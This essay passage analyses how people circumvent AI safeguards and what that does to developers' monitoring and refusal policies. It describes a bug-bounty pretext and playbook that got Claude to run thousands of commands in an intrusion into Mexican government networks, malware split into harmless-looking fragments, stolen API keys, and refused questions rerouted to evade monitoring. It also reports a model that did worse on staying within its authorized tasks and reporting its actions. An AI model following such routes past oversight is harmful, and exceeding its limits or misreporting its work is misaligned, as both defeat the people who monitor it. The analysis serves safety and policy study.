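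However, all three set out to test safeguards and had reasons to report what they found. A fraud investigator who wants her training email finished by noon isn't testing safeguards and has less reason to report a problem. These cases are good evidence that reports are useful, but not that routine users would make them.

Developers also rely on testers other than their customers. In *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, Rozen and Godoy describe a programme that gives US government scientists access to unreleased models to assess their risks. When such testers find more jailbreaks before release, it matters less whether customers report the ones they find.

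The best evidence that safeguards can withstand persistent attack comes from Anthropic's tests of its improved "constitutional classifiers", published in January 2026. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none found a jailbreak that made the model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The classifiers covered a narrow range of extremely dangerous subjects, such as chemical and biological weapons, so the result doesn't contradict GAO's success a few months later in bypassing safeguards on homemade bombs. The result also doesn't guarantee that safeguards elsewhere are as strong, since the UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to develop its first jailbreak of Fable 5.

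In the example, a stronger classifier could make up for lenient enforcement. If finding a jailbreak took 1,000 attempts instead of 50, with a 0.5% chance of a ban each time, only about 0.7% of users would get through all 1,000 without being banned. But once one of them shared a working phrase, the next person would need only one attempt, until the developer learned of the phrase and closed the gap.

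## What circumvention does to monitoring data

A developer has to find gaps in its safeguards before it can close them, and much of what it knows about misuse comes from monitoring its own models. When employees circumvent safeguards for honest reasons, their sessions can look like a criminal's in that data, and the developer can record the stories they tell the model as fact.

### What a developer can learn from its records

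Classifiers provide the most direct evidence. When a classifier flags a request, the developer learns that somebody asked for something the developer's rules forbid, or something similar. A flag reveals little about the user's purpose, so investigators also look at the account: when the user opened it, where they connect from, whether it shares an address or payment card with banned accounts, and what else they have asked for.

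Developers also sort large numbers of sessions by topic or behaviour to see how people use their models. Anthropic did this when it measured how often Claude Code users let the agent act without approval. Ratings and complaints show what users thought of the answers. Developers use these studies and feedback mostly to decide where their rules are too strict or too loose. They use flags and account patterns to help find people who mean harm.

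### What Anthropic's investigators found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The researchers planned to look for mutations that enhance the virus and build them into live copies. Such work can lead to vaccines as well as weapons, and the applicants appeared to be civilians. Anthropic investigated, partly because they intended to do the work at a military research institute, and found an online platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

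Other investigations started from outside tips. A research group alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about fake grassroots posts in Kenya. In another case, account data and flagged content together linked a user to Chinese military research institutions. The user was building software for suppressing air defences.

Some operations gave classifiers little to detect. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary roleplay and showed neither the deception nor the money involved. An Iranian hacker split malware projects into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent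 against the fragments.

Jailbreaking by users with legitimate purposes probably did little to hide operations like these, because the operations did not depend on an obvious jailbreak. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases from those it had detected. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how much misuse goes undetected, though they do show which signals can expose it.

### How honest jailbreaks dilute the flags

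Honest jailbreaks do more damage when a developer uses signs of jailbreaking to find malicious users. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000,000 sessions are malicious and that all 100 use a jailbreak. A detector flags 90% of sessions that contain a jailbreak, whoever is typing, and never flags any others. If $L$ legitimate sessions also contain a jailbreak, the share of flagged sessions that are malicious is

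$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.9\times 100}{0.9\times 100+0.9\times L}=\frac{100}{100+L}$$

| Legitimate sessions with a jailbreak | Flagged sessions | Malicious share of flagged sessions | Malicious sessions found by a team that can review 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 990 | about 9% | 90 |
| 20,000 | 18,090 | about 0.5% | about 5 |

The detector catches 90 malicious sessions in every row, but in the last row the team would have to read about 200 flagged sessions to find one malicious session. The detection rate cancels out of the formula, so a detector that caught 99% of jailbreaks would leave the malicious share of flagged sessions unchanged.

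Real detectors also flag sessions that contain no jailbreak. If this one wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would add about 10,000 false alarms. The malicious share of flagged sessions would then be 0.8% with 1,000 honest jailbreaks and 0.3% with 20,000. The extra honest jailbreaks would still make malicious sessions harder to find, but by a factor of less than three instead of about 18. Honest circumvention therefore does the most damage to monitoring at developers with the most accurate detectors.

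These numbers are invented. Twenty thousand sessions would be 2% of the total, which may be far too high for a public chatbot but is more plausible on a platform for security professionals.

The same dilution can happen to a single pretext. Suppose that half of malicious sessions include a claim to be an authorized security tester. The odds that a random session is malicious start at about 1 to 10,000. If 0.1% of legitimate sessions also include the claim, it is 500 times as common in malicious sessions and raises those odds to about 1 to 20. If 2% do, it is only 25 times as common and raises them to about 1 to 400. The student defenders who mentioned permission met more refusals, so honest testers may prefer a different story, such as a university exercise, and dilute that signal instead.

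Jailbreaks by honest users do less harm if the developer only wants to repair its safeguards. An analyst's jailbreak exposes the same weakness as a thief's, and thousands of flagged examples would give engineers more material to work with, though they would also make the thief harder to find.

### The intrusion into Mexican government systems

In December 2025, a hacker began using Claude to break into Mexican government networks. The hacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a reward for finding flaws in an organization's systems, and asked it to test the federal tax authority's defences. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the Israeli firm Gambit Security found that the hacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

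When the hacker added instructions to delete logs and command history, Claude called them "red flags" and replied that people doing legitimate bug-bounty work need to document their actions, not hide them. The hacker then stopped discussing it and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past its safeguards. Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, although it still refused some requests.

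Investigators later recovered more of the record from the attacker's servers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) counts 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, and nine compromised agencies. It dates the intrusion from late December to mid-February, longer than the month Gambit first reported. Check Point Research attributes the intrusion to one person, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) refers to a small group. Among the supposed victims, Mexico's electoral institute said it had identified no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had got into its systems.

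An honest tester might begin in much the same way, by naming a network, saying she had permission to test it and, after a refusal, pasting in prepared instructions. If her team kept a shared file of working prompts, her session could show the same sudden switch from conversation to playbook. In the example of a million sessions, the 34 from the Mexican intrusion would make up about a third of the malicious ones, and they could easily go unnoticed among thousands of sessions like hers.

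The instruction to delete logs is a better clue than the bug-bounty story because most honest testers have no reason to delete logs. It is still imperfect, since some authorized exercises test whether defenders notice a hidden intruder, and a thief who learns that the instruction causes refusals can leave it out.

Even a real record of bug-bounty work is weak evidence of a user's good intent. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected genuine bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into.

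The Mexican case shows that honest and criminal sessions can overlap, but it does not show that honest jailbreaks helped the hacker escape notice. Gambit found the intrusion through publicly available evidence that included the hacker's conversations with Claude. Anthropic then investigated, stopped the activity and banned the hacker's accounts. Claims Journal does not report whether Anthropic's systems had already flagged the accounts.

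### Reviewers who see too many false alarms

With 20,000 honest jailbreaks in the example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.5% of the time. Hospitals have studied for decades whether people in this position stop paying attention, because their prescribing software warns doctors about possible allergies, drug interactions and wrong doses.

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. They thought many overrides might be justified. One likely cause of mistakes they listed was low specificity, meaning that the software raises too many alarms about safe prescriptions.

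*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a newer review of 23 studies, found almost the same range of override rates, from 46.2% to 96.2%. Depending on the study, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. All five studies that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

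Doctors who override many alerts may be judging each one correctly, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are tired of alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. One was overload from too many alerts to sort through. The other was desensitization, in which people gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen before.

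The results supported the overload explanation. For each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit, their likelihood of accepting one fell by 30%. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders about the same patient rose. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, but the test covered only six of them. The evidence on overload is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues note that the 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Ray and Wilson (2026), in a review of earlier reviews, add that researchers lack clear criteria for identifying alert fatigue.

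The comparison with AI developers is also loose. Reading flags is a reviewer's job, whereas a doctor sees alerts while trying to treat someone, so reviewers should be less likely to overlook them. But a doctor can examine the patient, while a reviewer often can't check whether a user had permission to test a network. A developer might also respond to too many flags by making its detector less sensitive, which would reduce the reviewers' workload but let more malicious sessions through. Nobody appears to have published a study of how reviewers at AI companies handle large numbers of flags.

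### Office work recorded as fiction

Pretexts can also distort usage statistics. The bank investigator's phishing email is recorded as fiction, and the insurance analyst's malware question as homework. If a military analyst presented target selection as a game, as Vals AI did in its tests, the request would be recorded as gaming.

Suppose a model handles 10,000 security sessions and 20,000 fiction sessions in a month, and users disguise a fifth of the security sessions as fiction. The developer would count 8,000 security sessions and 22,000 fiction sessions. Users would mostly disguise the requests that the model refuses, so the developer would underestimate demand from the professionals whose work its rules fit worst, and might see less reason to offer them an exemption.

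If those users first asked plainly and were refused, a developer could still search the logs for refused requests that the same account soon repeated in another form. But a new colleague who starts from the team's shared file may never ask plainly, in which case the logs would not contain an initial refusal.

User feedback could mislead the developer in the same way. The investigator might give her phishing email a high rating, and the developer would think the rating came from a satisfied novelist. Once she has the email, she has little reason to complain about the refusal, much as hospital nurses seldom reported the problems they had worked around.

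False labels can do further damage if the developer trains a classifier on them. If the training data labels the investigator's session as harmless fiction, the classifier may learn to allow phishing emails whenever they come with a story. If the developer instead notices that people use novels as cover, the classifier may start blocking real novelists. How serious these errors are depends on how many users disguise their work, which nobody has measured.

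### Deployments that return little or no data

A mislabelled session at least leaves a record, but some customers use models under zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. A classifier may still be able to check a request as it passes, but investigators cannot read the conversation later or compare it with others.

The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its customers' questions. Its builders also used Claude outside that service, where they described academic researchers as customers sensitive to Anthropic's blocks. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners.

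The builders then removed another source of data by sending more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. One of their software tests failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the builders had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. An honest company might build the same thing for its own staff, and the model's developer would then receive fewer of the requests it needs to find false refusals.

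Use on classified networks can be even harder to monitor. Anthropic cannot see the prompts sent to Claude Gov there, so it learns of jailbreaks, mistakes and false refusals only if somebody reports them. A developer's usage statistics then leave out much of the intelligence and military work at issue in the dispute over safeguards.

OpenAI says its agreement with the Department of War gives it a better view of how its models are used. The agreement prohibits using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. The company says that running the models and classifiers itself lets it "independently verify" that the department respects these limits, and that it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. Under language added in March 2026, the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate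 agreement to use the models.

OpenAI has not explained what its cleared staff can read, how long it keeps records, or whether flagged prompts can leave the classified network to improve safeguards elsewhere. These details matter because a classifier that checks one request at a time could easily miss mass surveillance. Looking up one person's public posts may be routine, and the pattern might appear only across thousands of lookups. Someone would need to be able to compare requests over time to verify that users are respecting a limit on mass surveillance.

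### What identity and account history can restore

Developers can reply that they can judge a session by more than its wording. For example, a new account might connect through an anonymizing service and share a payment card with banned users. If a pretext is only 25 times as common in malicious sessions as in legitimate ones, but this second clue is 20 times as common and independent of the first, the combined factor is back to 500 (25 × 20).

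Verifying identities can help investigators separate out honest users. Suppose that 19,000 of the 20,000 honest jailbreak sessions come from verified employees of security firms and government agencies. If investigators give those sessions a lower priority, only 1,000 honest sessions remain in the main queue, and the malicious share of that queue rises from 0.5% back to about 9%.

The calculation assumes that no malicious user has a verified account. If 30 of the 100 malicious sessions ran on verified employees' stolen logins, the detector would flag 27, but they would be in the low-priority queue with 17,100 honest sessions. Anthropic found that criminals already try to hide behind legitimate users' access. One French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model through a customer's account. The hacktivist mixed this traffic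 with that of the keys' owners. Another group relayed victims through real identity checks on other companies' services and captured the verified sessions.

To restore the signal, the developer therefore needs to know which employee is using an account, notice when the account's behaviour changes, and keep enough history to compare. A single passport scan is not enough. The developer also needs an employer that will confirm whether a particular test or investigation is real. Verification schemes can supply some of this information. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that safe access to such capabilities will require both institutional signals and data retention.

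Knowing users' names and employers also helps investigators decide where to look, but they still have to read the work to judge whether it is a concern. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The people in its biology cases were working scientists, and the company did not allege that they meant harm.

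That is hard to reconcile with zero retention, which some institutions have good reasons to want. An insurance company investigating a break-in may not want a supplier to store a description of its weak points, and an intelligence agency may have no legal way to share its prompts. Developers may therefore find it hardest to keep records of the honest jailbreaks that most need explaining.

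## Whether circumvention pushes developers to weaken refusals

A developer whose model refuses a paying customer can lose money quickly. The customer knows which model refused, can complain to the salesperson who handles its account, and can threaten to buy from a competitor. If the model answers, any harm may come months later, the victims will probably be strangers, and investigators may never trace it to the model. Commercial pressure could therefore weaken refusals even if nobody jailbroke a model. Routine circumvention might add to that pressure or relieve it.

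### What a workaround does to the incentive

Suppose that a customer pays a developer $V$ a year, and that strict refusals create a chance $q$ of losing that customer. Loosening the refusals would raise the yearly chance of a serious misuse by $d$. The misuse would do damage $H$, and the developer would bear a share $s$ of it through lawsuits, lost reputation or new regulation. A developer that considered only its own finances would loosen the refusals when

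$$qV > s\,d\,H$$

Suppose a developer could avoid a 10% chance of losing a $50 million contract by loosening its refusals. That would spare it an expected loss of $5 million. If loosening also adds a 1% chance of $2 billion in damage, the expected damage is $20 million. If the developer bears a tenth of that, its expected net gain is $3 million, while other people bear $18 million in expected damage.

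Workarounds reduce the commercial pressure on a developer to weaken refusals, because staff who can get past a refusal stop complaining about it and the customer is less likely to leave. But a developer that learns how easily people get past its refusals may decide that the refusals prevent little misuse, and that dropping them would do little further damage.

| Situation | Expected cost to the developer of keeping refusals (millions of dollars) | Expected cost to the developer of loosening them (millions of dollars) | Cheaper choice |
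|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have no workaround | 5 | 2 | Loosen |
| Staff have a workaround, and the developer doesn't know (the chance of losing the customer falls to 2%) | 1 | 2 | Keep |
| Staff have the same workaround, and the developer concludes that refusals prevent only a quarter as much misuse as it had thought | 1 | 0.5 | Loosen |

Staff behave the same way whether or not the developer knows about the workaround. Circumvention hides demand for looser rules if it stays secret, and can make the rules look pointless if the developer discovers it. The developer can also repair the safeguard once someone has shown that it fails, an option the table leaves out.

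Nobody appears to have measured either effect, and developers don't base every decision on finances. Anthropic kept its last two limits on military use at the risk of losing the Pentagon as a customer. The restrictions developers have loosened and tightened, and the reasons they gave, are better evidence than the formula.

### Models built to refuse less

Claude Gov is the clearest case of a developer loosening refusals for institutional users. Anthropic says in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It built them using direct feedback from government customers and put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

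A model can refuse less without helping with more dangerous things. A model trained for the public might refuse to summarize a document just because it is marked classified, even when the analyst asking has the right clearance. Removing that refusal would correct a mistake without weakening any protection. Anthropic published no refusal rates for Claude Gov and no examples of requests it newly accepts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change corrected mistakes like this.

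OpenAI, Google and xAI were still doing only unclassified work for the Pentagon when they agreed to exempt it from the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. A senior official told Axios that one of the three had also accepted "all lawful purposes" as the standard for both classified and unclassified work, and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. Axios didn't specify which guardrails the companies lifted. If they changed only their usage terms, the models might have kept refusing the same requests.

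Military customers also have unusually direct ways to tell developers what they want. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all provided for "iterative refinement" of models for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place its engineers with military units, including combatant commands. An engineer who works alongside analysts can hear about a false refusal the same day. The bank's fraud investigator has no such colleague, so she has more reason to keep telling the model that she is a novelist.

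### The "minimal refusal rates" document

One of the contract documents went further than Claude Gov. It defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", and listed testing and refining them among OpenAI's deliverables. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the document was an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, numbered P00003. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with that number that day.

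OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the wording. Its spokesperson said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the department had agreed to remove it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official suggested the document might be a draft, promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow at some point. A department spokesperson eventually said the phrase did not appear in "any active Department of War contract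 with OpenAI".

That last statement may not apply to an earlier contract, since OpenAI signed a newer version on February 27. That version has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. Outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's account without the missing pages.

Even so, the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, because OpenAI attributes the wording to the department. If OpenAI's account is right, it turned down a large customer's request for fewer refusals. The phrase is vague. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought it probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also describe a model that rarely refuses routine staff work but still declines extreme requests, because a refusal rate depends heavily on which requests people make.

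### A ban on refusals that the government dropped

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, proposed a broader rule in March 2026. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose. Under the clause, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's discretionary policies.

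The draft added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) read this to mean that the ban covered filters and other guardrails that act while the model is in use, rather than behaviour trained into the model. On that reading, a supplier would have had to switch off a classifier that blocked an agency's lawful request, but could have kept the model's trained refusals. The agency's employee might have noticed little difference, because the model would still have declined to answer. On classified networks, where Claude Gov's trained refusals are the only automatic barrier, the ban might have changed very little.

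The draft also required suppliers to give agencies a way to complain and request changes. But if a complaint contained government data and confidential information, the supplier could use it only for that agency's contract. An agency that reported a false refusal might have got a better model for itself, while the bank's investigator kept getting the same refusal from the commercial version.

GSA (2026) published a revised draft for comment in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the draft dropped both the ban on refusals and the "any lawful purpose" licence. The new licence covered only the work described in each contract and the commercially available features needed for it. The three lawyers credit industry criticism for the changes to the draft as a whole, and advise contractors to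 record each time a commercial model declines a query relevant to government work. These records would give GSA and developers evidence of the false refusals that staff conceal when they quietly reword their requests.

GSA issued the clause in late September as a class deviation, a departure from its normal purchasing rules that remains policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause would take effect on October 19 and does not mention the ban on refusals returning. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides any conflicting supplier terms. An agency can therefore still reject some of a developer's conditions, but the attempt to forbid policy-based refusals across civilian government lasted about three months.

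The final clause gives the government other ways to pressure a supplier. The government can run its own automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and it can suspend use at any time. An agency that disliked a model's refusals could presumably stop using it even if no clause mentioned refusals.

### Reasons to tighten

Developers also make safeguards stricter, sometimes with considerable effort. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic reported that even with deliberately cautious settings, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Fable at first blocked almost every biology question, so this average understates how often biologists were blocked.

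Strict refusals can also make developers money by letting them release a model sooner. Anthropic says that a very broad biology classifier let it release Fable while it worked on a more precise one. Waiting for the better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Biologists got worse service, but programmers and office workers could start paying for the new model immediately. A developer may have to choose between releasing a dangerous model with heavy refusals and not releasing it, and the refusals then lose it less money.

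OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than the previous model in two evaluations, on staying within its authorized tasks and on reporting what it had done. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

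These tests concerned the model's own conduct, not whether it would help a user who asked for something forbidden. A model could stay within its authorized tasks and still be easy to jailbreak. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept an immediate commercial cost to avoid an uncertain harm, but it is weak evidence of how strict OpenAI's refusals are.

Public criticism can push developers in the same direction. After OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement on February 27, critics said that it still left room for mass surveillance of Americans. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approached the department within days to rework it. The original contract had mentioned only "private information", which could have allowed the department to buy location or web-browsing records from data brokers. The new language also covered personal information that anyone can buy.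 These were limits on use, not refusals built into the model, but they show that a developer may face a backlash over an agreement that looks too permissive, even before any harm has come to light.

### Two demands from one government

In early 2026 parts of the US government were asking suppliers for fewer refusals, but that June the Commerce Department's order over a reported jailbreak took Fable 5 offline. The March draft of the GSA clause contained a similar tension. It barred refusals based on a supplier's own policies, but also required suppliers to tell the government within seven days of finding that a change had weakened a model's guardrails. The final clause kept the reporting requirement.

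The Pentagon and GSA, as customers, wanted models to obey their own authorized staff. The Commerce Department, as a regulator, was worried about what anyone else, especially foreign nationals, might do with Fable. A developer can satisfy both demands if it can tell the two groups of users apart and give each its own safeguards. Anthropic was already partly doing this, with Claude Gov for national security customers, Mythos for vetted partners and Fable for the public.

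Circumvention will probably widen the gap between versions of a model rather than weaken refusals everywhere. A customer with a large contract can negotiate a version that refuses less, while the public version gets stricter because a government or a newspaper may hear about its jailbreaks. Institutions with legitimate specialist work but little bargaining power do worst. A bank's fraud team and an insurance company's security analyst have to use the public version, so they have more reason to look for a workaround than military staff with a negotiated model.

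The Fable shutdown also changed what a developer can expect to lose from a jailbreak. In the invented example, loosening refusals was attractive because the developer bore only a tenth of a distant harm. Anthropic lost its newest models for more than two weeks over a jailbreak that had no publicly known victim. Other developers could see that a weak safeguard might hurt them within days. But the government acted because somebody had reported the jailbreak. A bypass phrase that stays in a bank's shared file exposes the developer to no such loss, so institutional users who keep quiet don't add to this pressure to tighten refusals.

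### Whether jailbreaking itself changed anyone's rules

No public document appears to show a developer loosening its refusals because users were jailbreaking its models. Anthropic said it built Claude Gov in response to customers' feedback. Some of those customers may have been circumventing refusals before they complained, but the announcement doesn't mention it. The unredacted parts of the "minimal refusal rates" document that The Intercept describes don't explain why the Pentagon wanted the change. Anthropic said it narrowed Fable's biology classifier in August because the classifier was blocking too many harmless questions. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier.

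The best candidate for such a case is the September rule that let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. It permitted much of what Amazon's researchers had obtained by rewording their requests, and the dispute over their finding may have made the earlier restriction harder to defend. But security professionals had also complained openly about the restriction, and Anthropic had been promising to reduce false positives since the launch. The order of events therefore doesn't show how much the jailbreak, rather than the complaints, contributed to the change.

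There is better evidence that jailbreaks make developers stricter. Anthropic added a classifier in response to Amazon's report, opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable, and planned to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Jailbreaks are also part of the reason for the wide safety margin around Fable's classifiers. With a wide margin, a minor jailbreak may get a user an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but that answer is probably harmless. A developer that expects more jailbreaks may want a wider margin, which blocks more legitimate work and gives professionals more reason to jailbreak the model. Circumvention could then lead to stricter refusals and more circumvention, whereas the incentive argument predicts that refusals will gradually weaken. Anthropic has described how the margin helps against jailbreaks, but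 the claim that extra refusals lead to extra jailbreaking is an inference from studies of office security. It also doesn't match Fable's later history, in which Anthropic repeatedly cut the number of blocks between August and November.

A smaller dispute, in the week of Fable's launch, involved both complaints and the prospect of circumvention. The model had safeguards, invisible to users, against helping people develop advanced language models. After users objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson said, adding that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas an invisible one can target requests more narrowly and make very few mistakes.

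Anthropic made a change within days of users' complaints, but it did not loosen the rule. It had hidden the safeguard partly because it expected people to test a visible one for gaps, and it had to plan for that whether or not anyone had yet found a way around the safeguard.

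## Whether approved access can replace circumvention

A developer can remove much of the reason to probe a safeguard by giving professionals an authorized way past it. People who fear drift and people who see workarounds as repairs could both accept this. The insurance company's security analyst would get her malware question answered without posing as a student, and her team would have no exceptions to hide. If most honest users took the authorized route, a jailbreak would again be a sign that something was wrong.

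OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for cybersecurity.

### What the programmes unlock

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access under the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's general models, but leaves the models' trained refusals in place. Daybreak Red gives access to separate models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

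OpenAI tested both levels on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters therefore enabled almost none of this work, because the model still refused it. The test covered only the advanced tasks that OpenAI directs to Red, so it doesn't show how well Blue serves ordinary defenders.

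On October 6, 2026, Anthropic divided its single-level Cyber Verification Program into three levels. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work". The table combines information from OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Access | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Waiting time |
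|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, code review | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organizations | Vulnerability research, testing whether exploits work | None stated |
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Target of two days |
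| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | No target |

OpenAI released its newest cyber model more narrowly. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the model went first to a select group of Red customers on November 5, with the rest due to get it over the following weeks.

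Anthropic keeps members' data by default to look for misuse, and its staff can review sessions that automated checks flag. Organizations that already have a retention exemption for the company's strongest models can keep it when they join. OpenAI also monitors Daybreak accounts but treats data retention separately, and its *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that approval does not include zero data retention. Approved users therefore usually leave records that the developer can read, and they have no reason to disguise their work.

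Before October, Anthropic offered its strongest cyber models mainly through Project Glasswing, which it launched in April for organizations that secure critical software. CyberScoop reported that Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners and later added about 150 organizations in 15 countries. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Glasswing's members are moving to the Specialized tier.

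The Cyber Verification Program does not help biologists, because Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every tier. An equivalent programme for biology would have to review applicants' planned research as well as their identity, since the scientists behind the chikungunya application might have passed an identity check.

### A weaker model or a finished product

Fable 5 reduces circumvention in another way, by passing blocked requests to a weaker model. The user gets an answer immediately without needing approval or inventing a story, so the developer keeps an accurate record of what she asked. OpenAI does something similar with some cybersecurity requests, and in August it warned Daybreak customers on a help page that their requests could be rerouted even after approval.

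A weaker model is good enough when a request is sensitive but not difficult. Security textbooks cover the analyst's malware question, so Opus 4.8 could probably answer it, unless its own safeguards also blocked the request. A biologist working on a new protein, or a tester looking for an unknown flaw in a complex program, may need the stronger model's abilities. Handing requests to a weaker model therefore solves the easier cases, but these specialists would still have most of their reason to jailbreak.

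A developer can also let people use the strong model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model. Since August, Claude Enterprise customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This would help the analyst repair her company's claims program, but not deal with the unfamiliar program on her colleague's laptop, because that isn't her company's code.

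### One analyst's request

Suppose the analyst's company has a Claude Enterprise plan but has never applied for verification, and Claude refuses her malware question. Defense access covers malware analysis, but she can't apply for it herself because Anthropic accepts only one application per organization, and it must come from an account owner.

The owner must supply the company's registration details, proof of identity and a description of the team's work. The company must also confirm that its staff use a second login step and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

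| Stage | What has to happen | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The analyst persuades the account owner to apply | Hours or days (a guess) |
| Application | The owner gathers the documents and confirms the security controls | Half a day, or weeks if the controls are missing (a guess) |
| Approval | Anthropic reviews the company | Two days (Anthropic's target) |
| Activation | An administrator assigns the access to the analyst's role | Minutes or hours (a guess) |

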